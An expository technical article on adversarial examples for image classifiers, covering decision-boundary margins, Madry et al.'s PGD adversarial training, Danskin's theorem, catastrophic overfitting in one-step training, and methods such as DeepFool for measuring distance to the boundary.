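# Adversarial Examples and Decision Boundaries: The Madry et al. View of Robust Training and the Measured Distances

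## Decision boundaries, margins and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "truck". An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. Two groups described such attacks in 2013. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found adversarial examples in deep networks and named them. For every image they tried, they could compute a barely visible change that altered the label, and in one display the network AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper put online in 2017, attacked classifiers of handwritten digits and detectors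 of malicious PDF files. They altered each input by following the gradient of the classifier's score, while staying within a maximum distance of the original. Researchers have since produced many attacks, defences and attempted explanations, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from the observation that slight changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it.

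### Images as points

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so it corresponds to a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Changing the image moves the point. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, and ordinary image files store 256 levels of brightness, so the smallest step a file can record is 1/255, or about 0.004.

Three collections of labelled images recur in the research. MNIST, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges make available in *The MNIST Database*, holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, and Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* gives the size of each image as 3,072 values. ImageNet is much larger, with more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes according to *Deep Convolutional Neural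 Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016). It supplied the images for an annual recognition contest, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues document in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

For an input x, a classifier with c classes computes c scores, f₁(x) to f_c(x), and returns the class with the highest score. The inputs that receive a given label form that class's decision region, and the regions meet at the decision boundary. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion et al., 2020) defines this boundary as the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. A tie between lower scores does not count. If "cat" and "dog" both score 0.2 while "truck" scores 0.6, the input lies inside the truck region. With only two classes, the sign of the difference f(x) = f₁(x) − f₂(x) gives the label, and the boundary is the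 set where f(x) = 0.

The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point of the decision boundary. This distance depends on the norm used to measure the size of a change, so a margin means little unless its norm is stated. The two most common norms in this literature are ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 is a change of size 0.01 in ℓ∞ and 0.55 in ℓ2, whereas changing one value by 0.55 is a change of size 0.55 in both.

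In support vector machines, a family of classifiers that predates deep learning, the margin is the smallest distance to the boundary over the whole training set. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) distinguishes this from the sense used here, in which every input has its own margin. This margin does not depend on the true label, so a misclassified image has one too, measured from the wrong side of the boundary.

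The ε-ball around x is the set of inputs within distance ε of it. It is a round ball in ℓ2 and a cube with sides of length 2ε in ℓ∞. In 3,072 dimensions, the corners of that cube are about 55ε from its centre in straight-line distance, because √3072 ≈ 55.4.

### A small margin is an adversarial example

We assume that the classifier's scores vary continuously with the input, as they do in the usual networks. If some point x′ in the ε-ball around a correctly labelled image x gets a different label, then the margin at x is at most ε. The straight line from x to x′ stays inside the ball, because both the round ball and the cube are convex. The original class has the highest score at x and another class has it at x′, so two classes must tie for the highest score somewhere on the line. That point is on the decision boundary and within ε of x.

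Conversely, if the margin is at most ε, the ball contains a boundary point, and the label changes at that point or just beyond it. So a correctly classified input has an adversarial example within ε exactly when its margin is at most ε.

Whether a point exactly on the decision boundary counts as misclassified is a convention. Fawzi and colleagues count it. Under the opposite convention, a perturbation must go past the boundary by some arbitrarily small amount. An exception would be a point where two class scores become equal without crossing, but a tiny change in the weights removes such cases. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls an input ε-robust only when the distance to a changed label is strictly greater than ε, which fits Fawzi and colleagues' convention.

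Pixel values also have limits. The nearest boundary point might require a pixel value of −0.02 or 1.03, which no image file can store. Szegedy and colleagues therefore searched for the smallest change that kept every value between 0 and 1. The argument above still holds with this restriction because the valid images form a convex box, but the relevant distance is now the distance to the nearest boundary point inside the box, which can be larger than the plain margin.

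The remaining condition is that the true label stays the same throughout the ball. A large enough ball around a picture of a cat contains pictures of dogs, and a classifier is right to change its answer for those. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook by Philipp Petersen and Jakob Zech, builds this condition into its definition of an adversarial example with a "ground-truth classifier", which represents how a human would label any input, including noisy pictures that no camera would produce. An altered input counts as adversarial only if the ground truth gives it the same meaningful label as the original. The book shows that when the trained classifier and the ground truth are both linear, with flat boundaries, x has an adversarial example whenever it is farther from the true boundary than from the trained one. If the two boundaries are at an angle to each other, x can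 have an adversarial example even when it is closer to the true boundary.

Under these conditions, "the boundary passes within ε of this image" and "this image has an adversarial example within ε" mean the same thing. The closeness of the boundary therefore redescribes the vulnerability of image classifiers and does not "explain" it, although Mickisch and colleagues use that word. The redescription is still useful because it replaces a yes-or-no question about a particular attack with a distance that one can try to measure.

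Three empirical questions follow. The first is how near the boundary is in real networks, and in which directions. The second is why it is near. Szegedy and colleagues suggested rare "pockets" in the input space, while Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed it to the nearly linear behaviour of networks. The third is how far training can move the boundary. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, for instance, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) train on the worst input they can find in an ℓ∞ ball around each data point.

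### The linear case

The exact margin of a deep network generally can't be computed in practice, but we can derive the margin of a linear classifier in a few lines of algebra. The linear case already shows much of what is puzzling about adversarial examples. A linear classifier has one weight per pixel value, collected in a vector w, and an offset b. Its score is s = w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of the pixel values, each multiplied by its weight. The label is the sign of s, and the boundary is the flat surface where s = 0.

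A change δ to the image shifts the score s by w·δ. The image reaches the boundary when this shift cancels the score, so w·δ = −s. The margin is the size of the smallest such δ.

In ℓ2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the shift to at most ‖w‖₂ times ‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ points along w. The smallest sufficient change therefore runs straight at the boundary, perpendicular to it, and

ℓ2 margin = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

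In ℓ∞, each pixel value may move by up to the same amount, say η. The most effective use of that allowance moves every pixel value by the full η, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that all the contributions push the score the same way. The total shift is η times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the ℓ1 norm of w. Hence

ℓ∞ margin = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁.

Zhao shows that when changes are measured in ℓp, the distance to a linear classifier's boundary is the absolute value of its score divided by the ℓq norm of its weights w, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. With several classes, there is a flat boundary for each other class, where its score equals the current class's score. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) computes the distance to each of these boundaries, using the difference between the two classes' weight vectors in place of w, and takes the smallest.

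A classifier's accuracy does not determine its margin. Fawzi and colleagues construct a task in which images contain one full line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the vertical images and darker by a in the horizontal ones. With images of 5 by 5 pixels and a = 0.02, the pixels of a vertical image sum to 5.5 and those of a horizontal image to 4.5, so a linear classifier that compares the sum with 5 makes no errors. By the formulas above, its ℓ∞ margin is 0.02 and its ℓ2 margin is 0.1. Dimming every pixel of a vertical image by slightly more than 0.02 therefore changes its label, whereas turning the vertical line into a horizontal one would require erasing four pixels and drawing four others, an ℓ2 change of about 2.8. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that no error-free linear classifier for this task has a larger average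 margin. A classifier that labels every image "vertical" is wrong half the time, but it has no decision boundary, so no change to an image can alter its label.

### An example with 3,072 weights

Dimension matters when the weights are spread over many pixels. A linear classifier for images of CIFAR-10 size has 3,072 weights. If each weight is either +1 or −1, their absolute values sum to 3,072, and so do their squares. For an image with a positive score s, the ℓ∞ margin is therefore s/3072, and since ‖w‖₂ = √3072, the ℓ2 margin is about s/55. The same altered image gives both margins here, because the smallest ℓ2 change that reaches the boundary also moves every pixel value by an equal amount against the sign of its weight.

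Now pick a direction at random instead. A typical random direction of unit length has components of size about 1/√3072, with haphazard signs. Each unit of movement along it changes the score by a sum of 3,072 such components, and because the signs are haphazard most of the sum cancels. What is left has a typical size of √3072 × 1/√3072 = 1. The distance to the boundary along a random direction is therefore about s, some 55 times the ℓ2 margin. (In roughly two directions out of three it is more than s.)

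If s = 12, the ℓ∞ margin is 0.0039, just under one brightness level out of 255. An attacker who shifts every pixel value by one level, with the right signs, lowers the score by 12.05 and flips the label. If the signs are random, the same one-level change typically moves the score by about 0.2. Random noise needs a standard deviation of about 0.22 per pixel value, or 55 brightness levels, before its typical effect on the score reaches 12. A person would see heavy grain in an image with that much noise but would not notice a one-level change. These figures ignore the limits on pixel values, which force an attacker to move some pixels further when others are already fully black or white.

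Goodfellow and colleagues note that if a linear model's weights have an average absolute value of m and its input has n dimensions, a change of ε per pixel can shift the score by εmn, which grows with n while ε stays fixed. Zero-mean noise does not shift the score on average, so adding random noise to the training images is an inefficient way to find inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

Real networks show the same gap. Szegedy and colleagues trained two small networks on MNIST and found that adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel (a root-mean-square figure, on the 0-to-1 scale) were enough to reduce accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise did far less damage, so a test using it would not have revealed this weakness. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, though larger than the adversarial changes, caused no errors in either network, and noise of 0.3 caused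 errors on 4 to 5 per cent of images. Noise of standard deviation 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the networks still labelled about half of them correctly.

The type of noise makes some difference. If a linear classifier put all its weight on a single pixel value, adding +ε or −ε at random to every pixel value would do the worst possible damage half of the time, because no other weighted changes would cancel it. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) obtains the factor of √d, where d is the number of dimensions, for linear classifiers, provided the weight vector is random.

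In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) show that an attacker can reach the boundary with a fairly small change even without access to the single closest direction. They restrict the attacker to the best direction within a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions. For linear classifiers, the distance to the boundary is then about √(d/m) times the margin. With one per cent of the dimensions, roughly 31 of the 3,072 in the example, the attacker needs a change only about ten times the minimum. At s = 12, this change has an ℓ2 length of 2.2, or about ten brightness levels per pixel value. They prove a similar relation for curved boundaries, provided the curvature is small enough compared with the margin, and the estimates were accurate on the deep image classifiers they tested.

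## The Madry et al. account of robust training

Adversarial training fits a classifier to altered inputs rather than the original data. At each training step, an attack alters the inputs to raise the current model's loss. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014 with a weak, single-step attack. Mądry and colleagues formulated it as an optimisation problem, chose a stronger attack to solve that problem approximately, and drew a picture of how the solution changes the decision boundary. Zhao still uses a version of this picture in 2026.

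### The drawing

In the left panel of the three-panel figure, a straight line separates the points of two classes. In the middle panel, each point is at the centre of a square, which is its ε-ball in ℓ∞. The same line cuts through some of the squares, and red stars mark adversarial examples, which are inside a square but on the wrong side of the line. In the right panel, a curve winds between the squares without touching any of them.

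The caption calls the figure "a conceptual illustration". It does not plot actual images or the measured boundary of any network.

We can use the formulas for linear classifiers to calculate whether the square around a point crosses the decision boundary. If the boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 and the point is (0.3, 0.5), the score is 0.3 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.2. The absolute weights sum to 2, so the ℓ∞ margin is 0.2/2 = 0.1. A square with ε = 0.15 crosses the line, because the coordinates of its upper right corner, (0.45, 0.65), sum to 1.10. A square with ε = 0.05 does not reach the line.

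If we add a point of the other class at (0.7, 0.5), which also has a margin of 0.1, the boundary has to turn but can stay straight. With ε = 0.15, the squares around the two points span x₁ from 0.15 to 0.45 and from 0.55 to 0.85, so the vertical line x₁ = 0.5 separates them.

If we add a third point at (0.7, 0.1), in the same class as the first, the original line still separates the points by class and the three squares do not overlap, but no straight line separates the squares by class. The corners (0.45, 0.65) and (0.85, 0.25) belong to the first class. Their midpoint, (0.65, 0.45), lies inside the other class's square, and any line with both corners on one side also has their midpoint on that side. A boundary with a right-angled bend can separate the squares by assigning every point with x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ > 0.3 to the second class. This raises all three margins from 0.1 to 0.2.

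Whether robustness requires a more complicated boundary depends on how the data are arranged. If two points of different classes are closer than 2ε in ℓ∞, the squares of radius ε around them overlap, and no boundary can separate the squares, however much it bends.

### The objective

A loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a classifier with weights θ does on an input x whose correct label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. Standard training minimises the average loss over the data. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss at each input with the highest loss anywhere in the ball around it:

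min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

E is the average over inputs and labels. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current classifier, and the outer minimisation is training. Mądry and colleagues trace this min-max form to work in statistics that Abraham Wald began in 1939. They also acknowledge two papers from 2015 that had applied versions of it to neural networks using one-step attacks.

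If the cross-entropy loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the correct class has more than half of the probability and therefore the highest score. So if the highest loss in the ball is below 0.69, the ball contains no adversarial example and the margin is greater than ε. This is the "guarantee" that Mądry and colleagues attach to a small adversarial loss. It requires the true maximum, and an attack's failure to find a high loss doesn't prove that there is none. The objective ρ is also an average over inputs, so if it is 0.069, as many as one input in ten could still have a worst-case loss of 0.69.

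The converse is false, because a high cross-entropy need not mean a wrong predicted label. Suppose there are three classes. At one point in the ball, the correct class has probability 0.34 and the others 0.33 each, so the loss is 1.08 and the predicted label is right. At another point, the correct class has probability 0.45 and a rival has 0.50, so the loss is 0.80 but the predicted label is wrong. An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects the first point over the second and misses the adversarial example.

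Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to the min-max form, in which attacker and classifier compete over the same loss. Cevher, a co-author, explains in lecture slides of the same title that cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error, so it is sensible to minimise in training but a poor objective for an attacker to maximise. The paper's attack instead tries each wrong class in turn and maximises the amount by which its score exceeds the correct class's, while training still minimises cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 this removed "robust overfitting", a decline in robust test accuracy late in training.

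### One training step

Madry et al. set ε to 8/255 in their CIFAR-10 experiments and ran the attack for seven steps of size α = 2/255.

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point in its cube, by adding to every pixel value a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
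3. Project the result back onto the cube. In ℓ∞ this only means clipping: any pixel value more than ε from its original goes back to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat the second and third operations until the attack has taken its seven steps.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered images, and change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

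The attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (It climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be more accurate, but it descends the negative of the loss.) In symbols, each of its steps is

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x^t, y)) ),

where Π is the projection. The sign of the gradient appears for the same reason as in the linear case.

A pixel with an original brightness of 120 is allowed to range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and the gradient is positive for the next two steps, it moves to 127 and then to 129, which the projection clips to 128. If the gradient's sign then reverses because other pixels have changed, the pixel moves back to 126.

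During training, Mądry and colleagues run the attack only once each time an image is used, because the image gets a new random start the next time. This still takes eight gradient computations, seven for the attack and one for the weights, where standard training takes one.

### Danskin's theorem

The weight update treats the altered image as fixed. Yet the altered image depends on the weights, and after the update the worst point in the cube may be somewhere else. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s, gives conditions under which this dependence can be ignored. For one image, let φ(θ) be the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over the allowed changes δ. Suppose that L is differentiable in θ, that its gradient is continuous, and that a single change δ* attains the maximum. Then

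∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

At the current weights, the worst-case loss φ has the same gradient as the loss at the worst perturbation δ*. Finding the worst input and then training on it as if it were ordinary data is therefore a correct gradient step on φ.

Neural networks satisfy these conditions only roughly. Many contain ReLU units, which output zero for every negative input and have a kink at zero, where the loss is not differentiable. Mądry and colleagues argue that the set of such points has measure zero, so training should never land on one.

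A bigger problem is that PGD finds local maxima, which may not be the highest. Mądry and colleagues propose treating a local maximum as the true maximum within a smaller set of changes. The update then lowers the loss against an attacker confined to that set, but the loss at the real worst point could still rise. A poor attack can even stall training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which the inner problem is to maximise max(x′, 0)² for x′ between −1 and 1. The answer is x′ = 1, but the function is flat at zero for every negative x′, and an attack that stops there can leave the weights with a gradient of zero.

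The theorem's formula also needs a unique maximiser. For ties, Mądry and colleagues stated a corollary that the gradient at any one of the maximisers, if it is not zero, gives a direction that lowers φ. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) proved this false in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Cevher gives a counterexample with one weight θ and one number δ between −1 and 1, where the loss is θδ and the worst-case loss φ is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ ties for the maximum. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and the update lowers θ, so |θ| increases, however small the step. The original proof is wrong to infer that φ falls in the direction opposite the gradient because it rises along the gradient, since a function can rise in both directions from a kink.

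In that example θ = 0 is already the best weight, but a tie can also lead to a bad step when the weights could still be improved. Suppose two changes to an image tie for the highest loss, and their gradients with respect to two weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Subtracting 0.01 times the first gradient from the weights lowers the first loss by 0.10 but raises the second by 0.08, so the worst-case loss rises. Lowering only the first weight would have reduced both losses.

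The practical importance of this is less clear. Latorre and colleagues designed an update based on the corrected theorem and report that, on CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster in early training for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a common layer that rescales a network's internal values). PGD training did better with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and they say that current theory cannot explain why. Mądry and colleagues observed that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Danskin's theorem is a good reason to try PGD training, but the evidence that it works is experimental.

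In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) study whether adversarial training converges for a linear classifier when the attacker and classifier take turns, each giving its best response to the other's last move. They prove that this process may never converge, even though the game has a unique equilibrium at which the classifier is robust. Practical training changes the weights by a small gradient step rather than a full best response, so the result is more a warning about the min-max idea than a description of what networks do.

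### The loss inside the ball

All of this depends on how well PGD solves the inner problem. The loss of a deep network is not a concave function of its input, so PGD run from one starting point might end at a local maximum when a much higher one exists elsewhere in the cube. In 2017 many researchers assumed the problem was intractable and used one-step approximations instead.

Mądry and colleagues examined the loss landscape directly by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 test images, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. They did this for networks with standard training and with adversarial training. For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no extreme outliers. The final losses were much lower for the adversarially trained networks.

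The maxima were distinct, though, and the distance between two of them was close to the expected distance between two random points in the cube, which is about 1.4 in ℓ2 for a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255. The changes that led to them were nearly at right angles to one another. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of the damaging changes pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so an attack that uses only that gradient would not find them.

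A first-order attack uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that if PGD reaches about the same loss from every starting point, no first-order attack can do significantly better, so a network that withstands PGD will withstand all first-order attacks. They compared this with cryptography, where a scheme counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it.

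The experiment supports the conjecture without settling it. It covered only ten images, and every run used PGD, so the result shows that separate PGD runs reach similar losses. Mądry and colleagues concede that isolated higher maxima may exist. The finding also weakens the case for using Danskin's theorem, because having many distant maxima with almost equal losses is close to having tied maxima, where applying the theorem is problematic.

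Croce and Hein (2020) ran a more direct test in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, using a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress slows and then restarts from the best point so far. On the robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues, it reached a higher loss than fixed-step PGD with momentum did at any step size they tried. The fixed-step runs tended to level off too low, so a plateau does not prove that an attack has found the maximum loss. The difference in robust accuracy was usually modest. Across 43 models, with both versions maximising cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was 54.8 per cent under the best fixed-step version and 54.0 per cent under the adaptive one.

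A larger failure occurs when the gradient vanishes. If a network gives the correct label a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is so small that a computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 defence for which this happened at almost every pixel value. Dividing all the network's scores by a constant restored the gradients and gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness, without changing any label or moving the decision boundary. Researchers use the term gradient masking for such effects, in which the attack fails although the boundary is close. Croce and Hein nonetheless listed adversarial training among the few defences that nobody had defeated by 2020.

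### The results of 2017

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a classifier predicts the correct label at every point in the ε-ball around the input. An attack can only give an upper bound on it, because a stronger attack may find adversarial examples that the first one missed.

On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network labelled 98.8 per cent of unaltered test digits correctly. Its accuracy was 93.2 per cent against PGD with 40 steps and one random start, and 89.3 per cent against the strongest attack they tried, which used 100 steps and 20 random starts. A network of the same design with standard training had an accuracy of 99.2 per cent on unaltered digits and 6.4 per cent against a one-step attack. The drop from 93.2 to 89.3 per cent qualifies the landscape result. The losses may be concentrated, but a few images in a hundred are misclassified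 only when the attack uses more steps and restarts.

Mądry and colleagues inspected the weights of the MNIST network and found that it thresholds its input. Only three of the 32 filters in the first layer were active, and each had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter compares one pixel value with a threshold and outputs zero below it. MNIST pixels are mostly near black or near white, and a change of 0.3 takes a black pixel only to 0.3 and a white one only to 0.7, so a threshold between those values removes most of the attacker's influence. Robustness dropped sharply once ε slightly exceeded 0.3. When they built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image. The thresholds can also mask gradients. In a later revision, Mądry and colleagues added that PGD had overestimated the adversarially trained network's robustness to ℓ2 changes,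 as an attack that doesn't use gradients showed.

CIFAR-10 was harder. The table shows the percentage of test images that the wider of Madry et al.'s two networks labelled correctly after three kinds of training, with ε = 8/255. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack.

| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM attack | PGD attack, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
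| Standard | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| On PGD examples | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

PGD training raised accuracy against the 20-step attack from 3.5 to 45.8 per cent but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about eight points. Madry and colleagues called the robustness significant "but still far from satisfactory". Later networks do considerably better.

### Why one-step training fails

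The middle row of the table is strange because a network trained on FGSM examples classified FGSM-attacked images more accurately than clean ones, but misclassified every image under PGD.

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and moves each pixel value by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of the gradient for that pixel. If the loss were linear within the cube, this would solve the inner problem exactly, for the reason given in the linear case. FGSM also takes far less computation than PGD. Mądry and colleagues found it a reasonable substitute at small ε, where the loss is often close to linear, but not at large ε.

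Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had already noticed the first half of the effect on ImageNet. A model trained on FGSM examples had 76.6 per cent accuracy on clean images and between 86 and 89 per cent on FGSM images, which they called "label leaking". The attack uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the pattern it adds can carry information about the label, and a network can learn to recognize that pattern. This cannot be the whole explanation, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect with attacks that never use the correct label. In that case, the one-step change slightly lowered the loss over a range of sizes, so it no longer worked as an attack.

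*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that one-step training can work if the attack starts at a random point in the cube. It also showed that under many settings accuracy against PGD suddenly falls to zero, even on the training data. The paper named this failure "catastrophic overfitting" and suggested checking PGD accuracy during training and stopping when it drops.

Kim, Lee and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, followed a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 and examined the straight line from each image to its FGSM example. Before the collapse, moving farther along this line made the attack stronger. Afterwards, the network labelled both the original and the full-length FGSM example correctly but got points in between wrong. On a picture of a dog, the label changed from dog to cat and back to dog. One-step training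 had made the network correct at the single point it checked, but the decision boundary now entered the ball between that point and the image.

A made-up curve shows how this makes the linear approximation fail. Let k run from 0 at the image to 1 at the full step, and let the correct class lead its closest rival by 1 − 8k + 8k². The slope at the image is −8, so a linear estimate predicts a lead of −7 at the full step, and FGSM takes that step. But the lead there is 1, the same as at the image, and it is negative only between about k = 0.15 and k = 0.85. If ε is eight brightness levels, the label first changes about 1.2 levels from the image, so the margin is no larger than that, even though the network classifies the FGSM image at eight levels correctly. PGD finds the error because it takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

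Kim and colleagues took the images that the network labels correctly both unaltered and at the full step, and measured this "distortion" as the percentage that get a wrong label somewhere in between, testing 100 points along each line. In one-step training, the distortion first appeared at epoch 22 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when PGD accuracy collapsed. Around epoch 45 the distortion disappeared and robustness returned, but after about epoch 71 the distortion came back and robustness was lost for good. Two multi-step methods showed no distortion over all 200 epochs. When Kim and colleagues instead trained on the shortest move along the line that changed the label, the one-step method no longer collapsed. This is better evidence than the matching epochs, because it suggests that the fixed length of the step caused the collapse, rather than its direction. *Understanding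 Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found a similar pattern in cross-sections of the decision boundary, with new boundaries forming around the perturbed points.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) showed that the random start helps because it makes the total change shorter on average, and the linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Wong and colleagues had suggested that it helps by making the training attacks more varied. At ε = 16/255 the random start was no longer enough. One-step training reached 22.2 per cent accuracy against a strong PGD attack, while PGD training reached 30.7 per cent.

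Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the collapse by saving a network's weights every 100 batches during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Between two successive saves, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44 to 11 per cent while accuracy on clean images rose from 73 to 80 per cent. The FGSM and PGD directions went from closely aligned (a cosine of 0.82) to unrelated (0.00). Pan then moved the weights gradually from a robust running average to their collapsed values. The one-step training loss changed by no more than 7.5 per cent, yet about three quarters of the robustness disappeared. The loss therefore gave the optimiser almost no signal to reverse the change. A weak PGD attack with three small steps did not detect the collapse, because accuracy against it rose to 86 per cent.

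Researchers still disagree about why the weights drift that way. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern instead of the image. *A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting*, a 2026 conference paper, attributes the collapse to rapid growth in the mixed second derivatives of the loss but says the fundamental cause is still poorly understood.

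### Low loss and boundary shape

The min-max objective requires a low loss throughout the ball around each input. If training achieves this, the boundary lies outside the balls. The objective does not otherwise constrain the boundary's shape. In the three-point example, the right-angled bend, a smooth curve through the same gap, and a curve with a hundred wiggles far from any data can all keep the squares on the correct side.

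The drawing also illustrates a second claim, that a boundary separating the balls is much more complicated than one separating only the points. This is true in the drawing because of where the points lie, but for images it is a hypothesis about how the ε-balls of different classes are arranged in thousands of dimensions and which of the many adequate boundaries training produces. Mądry and colleagues support it with experiments on network size, but the number of weights a network needs is only indirect evidence of how complicated its boundary is. Zhao states the claim more cautiously, writing that a boundary that separates all the balls "can be" more complex and "may be" harder to learn.

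*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (October 2026) proves a limit on how far adversarial training has to move the decision boundary, which is a separate property from how much the boundary bends. The result applies to two-class problems and classifiers of any form. Relative to the boundary of the Bayes classifier, the most accurate classifier possible for the data, the error in position is at most of order √ε, and less if the Bayes boundary has additional structure. Since √ε shrinks more slowly than ε, the guarantee is loose for small balls, and at ε = 0.01 it allows a displacement of order 0.1.

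Catastrophic overfitting shows that a network's decision boundary can be more complicated than a straight line without making the network robust. In the collapsed networks of Kim and colleagues, the boundary folded back on itself inside the ball, and the networks had no robustness to PGD.

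## How distance to a boundary is measured

A single division gives the margin of a linear classifier. Measuring the margin of a deep network means solving an optimisation problem with many local minima, and finding one boundary point doesn't show whether a closer one exists in another direction.

The exact distance to the boundary is hard to compute for a network of ReLU units. Once we fix which units output zero and which pass their input through, the network is linear and the nearest boundary point is easy to compute. But 50 units allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁵, and image classifiers have far more than 50 units. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, point out that the verification problem is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

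Most methods bound the distance to the boundary instead of computing it exactly. The size of the perturbation in any successful attack is an upper bound. A lower bound requires a proof that the model assigns the same label to every input within some distance. In the simplest proof, the top class's score leads by m, and its lead over any rival can shrink by at most K per unit of distance, so the boundary is at least m/K away.

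Some methods estimate the distance without giving an upper or lower bound. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced CLEVER, which estimates K from gradients at sampled points. Sampling can miss the steepest point, so the estimated distance may be too high. For some ImageNet images, the estimate exceeded the distance at which an attack had changed the label, which a true lower bound cannot do.

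### DeepFool

DeepFool, the attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the network as linear at the current point, steps to the boundary of that linear version, and repeats the calculation from there. For two classes with score difference g, each step is

r = − g(x) ∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖₂².

The gradient ∇g replaces the weight vector w in the linear formula, and the step has length |g(x)| / ‖∇g(x)‖₂. DeepFool stops when the label changes. Because the steps often converge to a point exactly on the boundary, it then multiplies the total change by 1.02 to cross it. With more than two classes, each step goes to the nearest linearised boundary.

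If DeepFool starts from the origin with g(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂ − 1, then g = −1 and the gradient (2x₁, 1) equals (0, 1), so the first step is (0, 1). That step reaches the boundary, where g = 0, at distance 1 from the origin.

Other points on the boundary are closer to the origin. Every boundary point satisfies x₂ = 1 − x₁², so its squared distance from the origin is x₁² + (1 − x₁²)² = x₁⁴ − x₁² + 1. This is smallest when x₁² = 1/2, at the points (±0.707, 0.5), where it equals 0.75. The true margin is therefore √0.75, or about 0.866, and DeepFool's estimate is 15 per cent too long.

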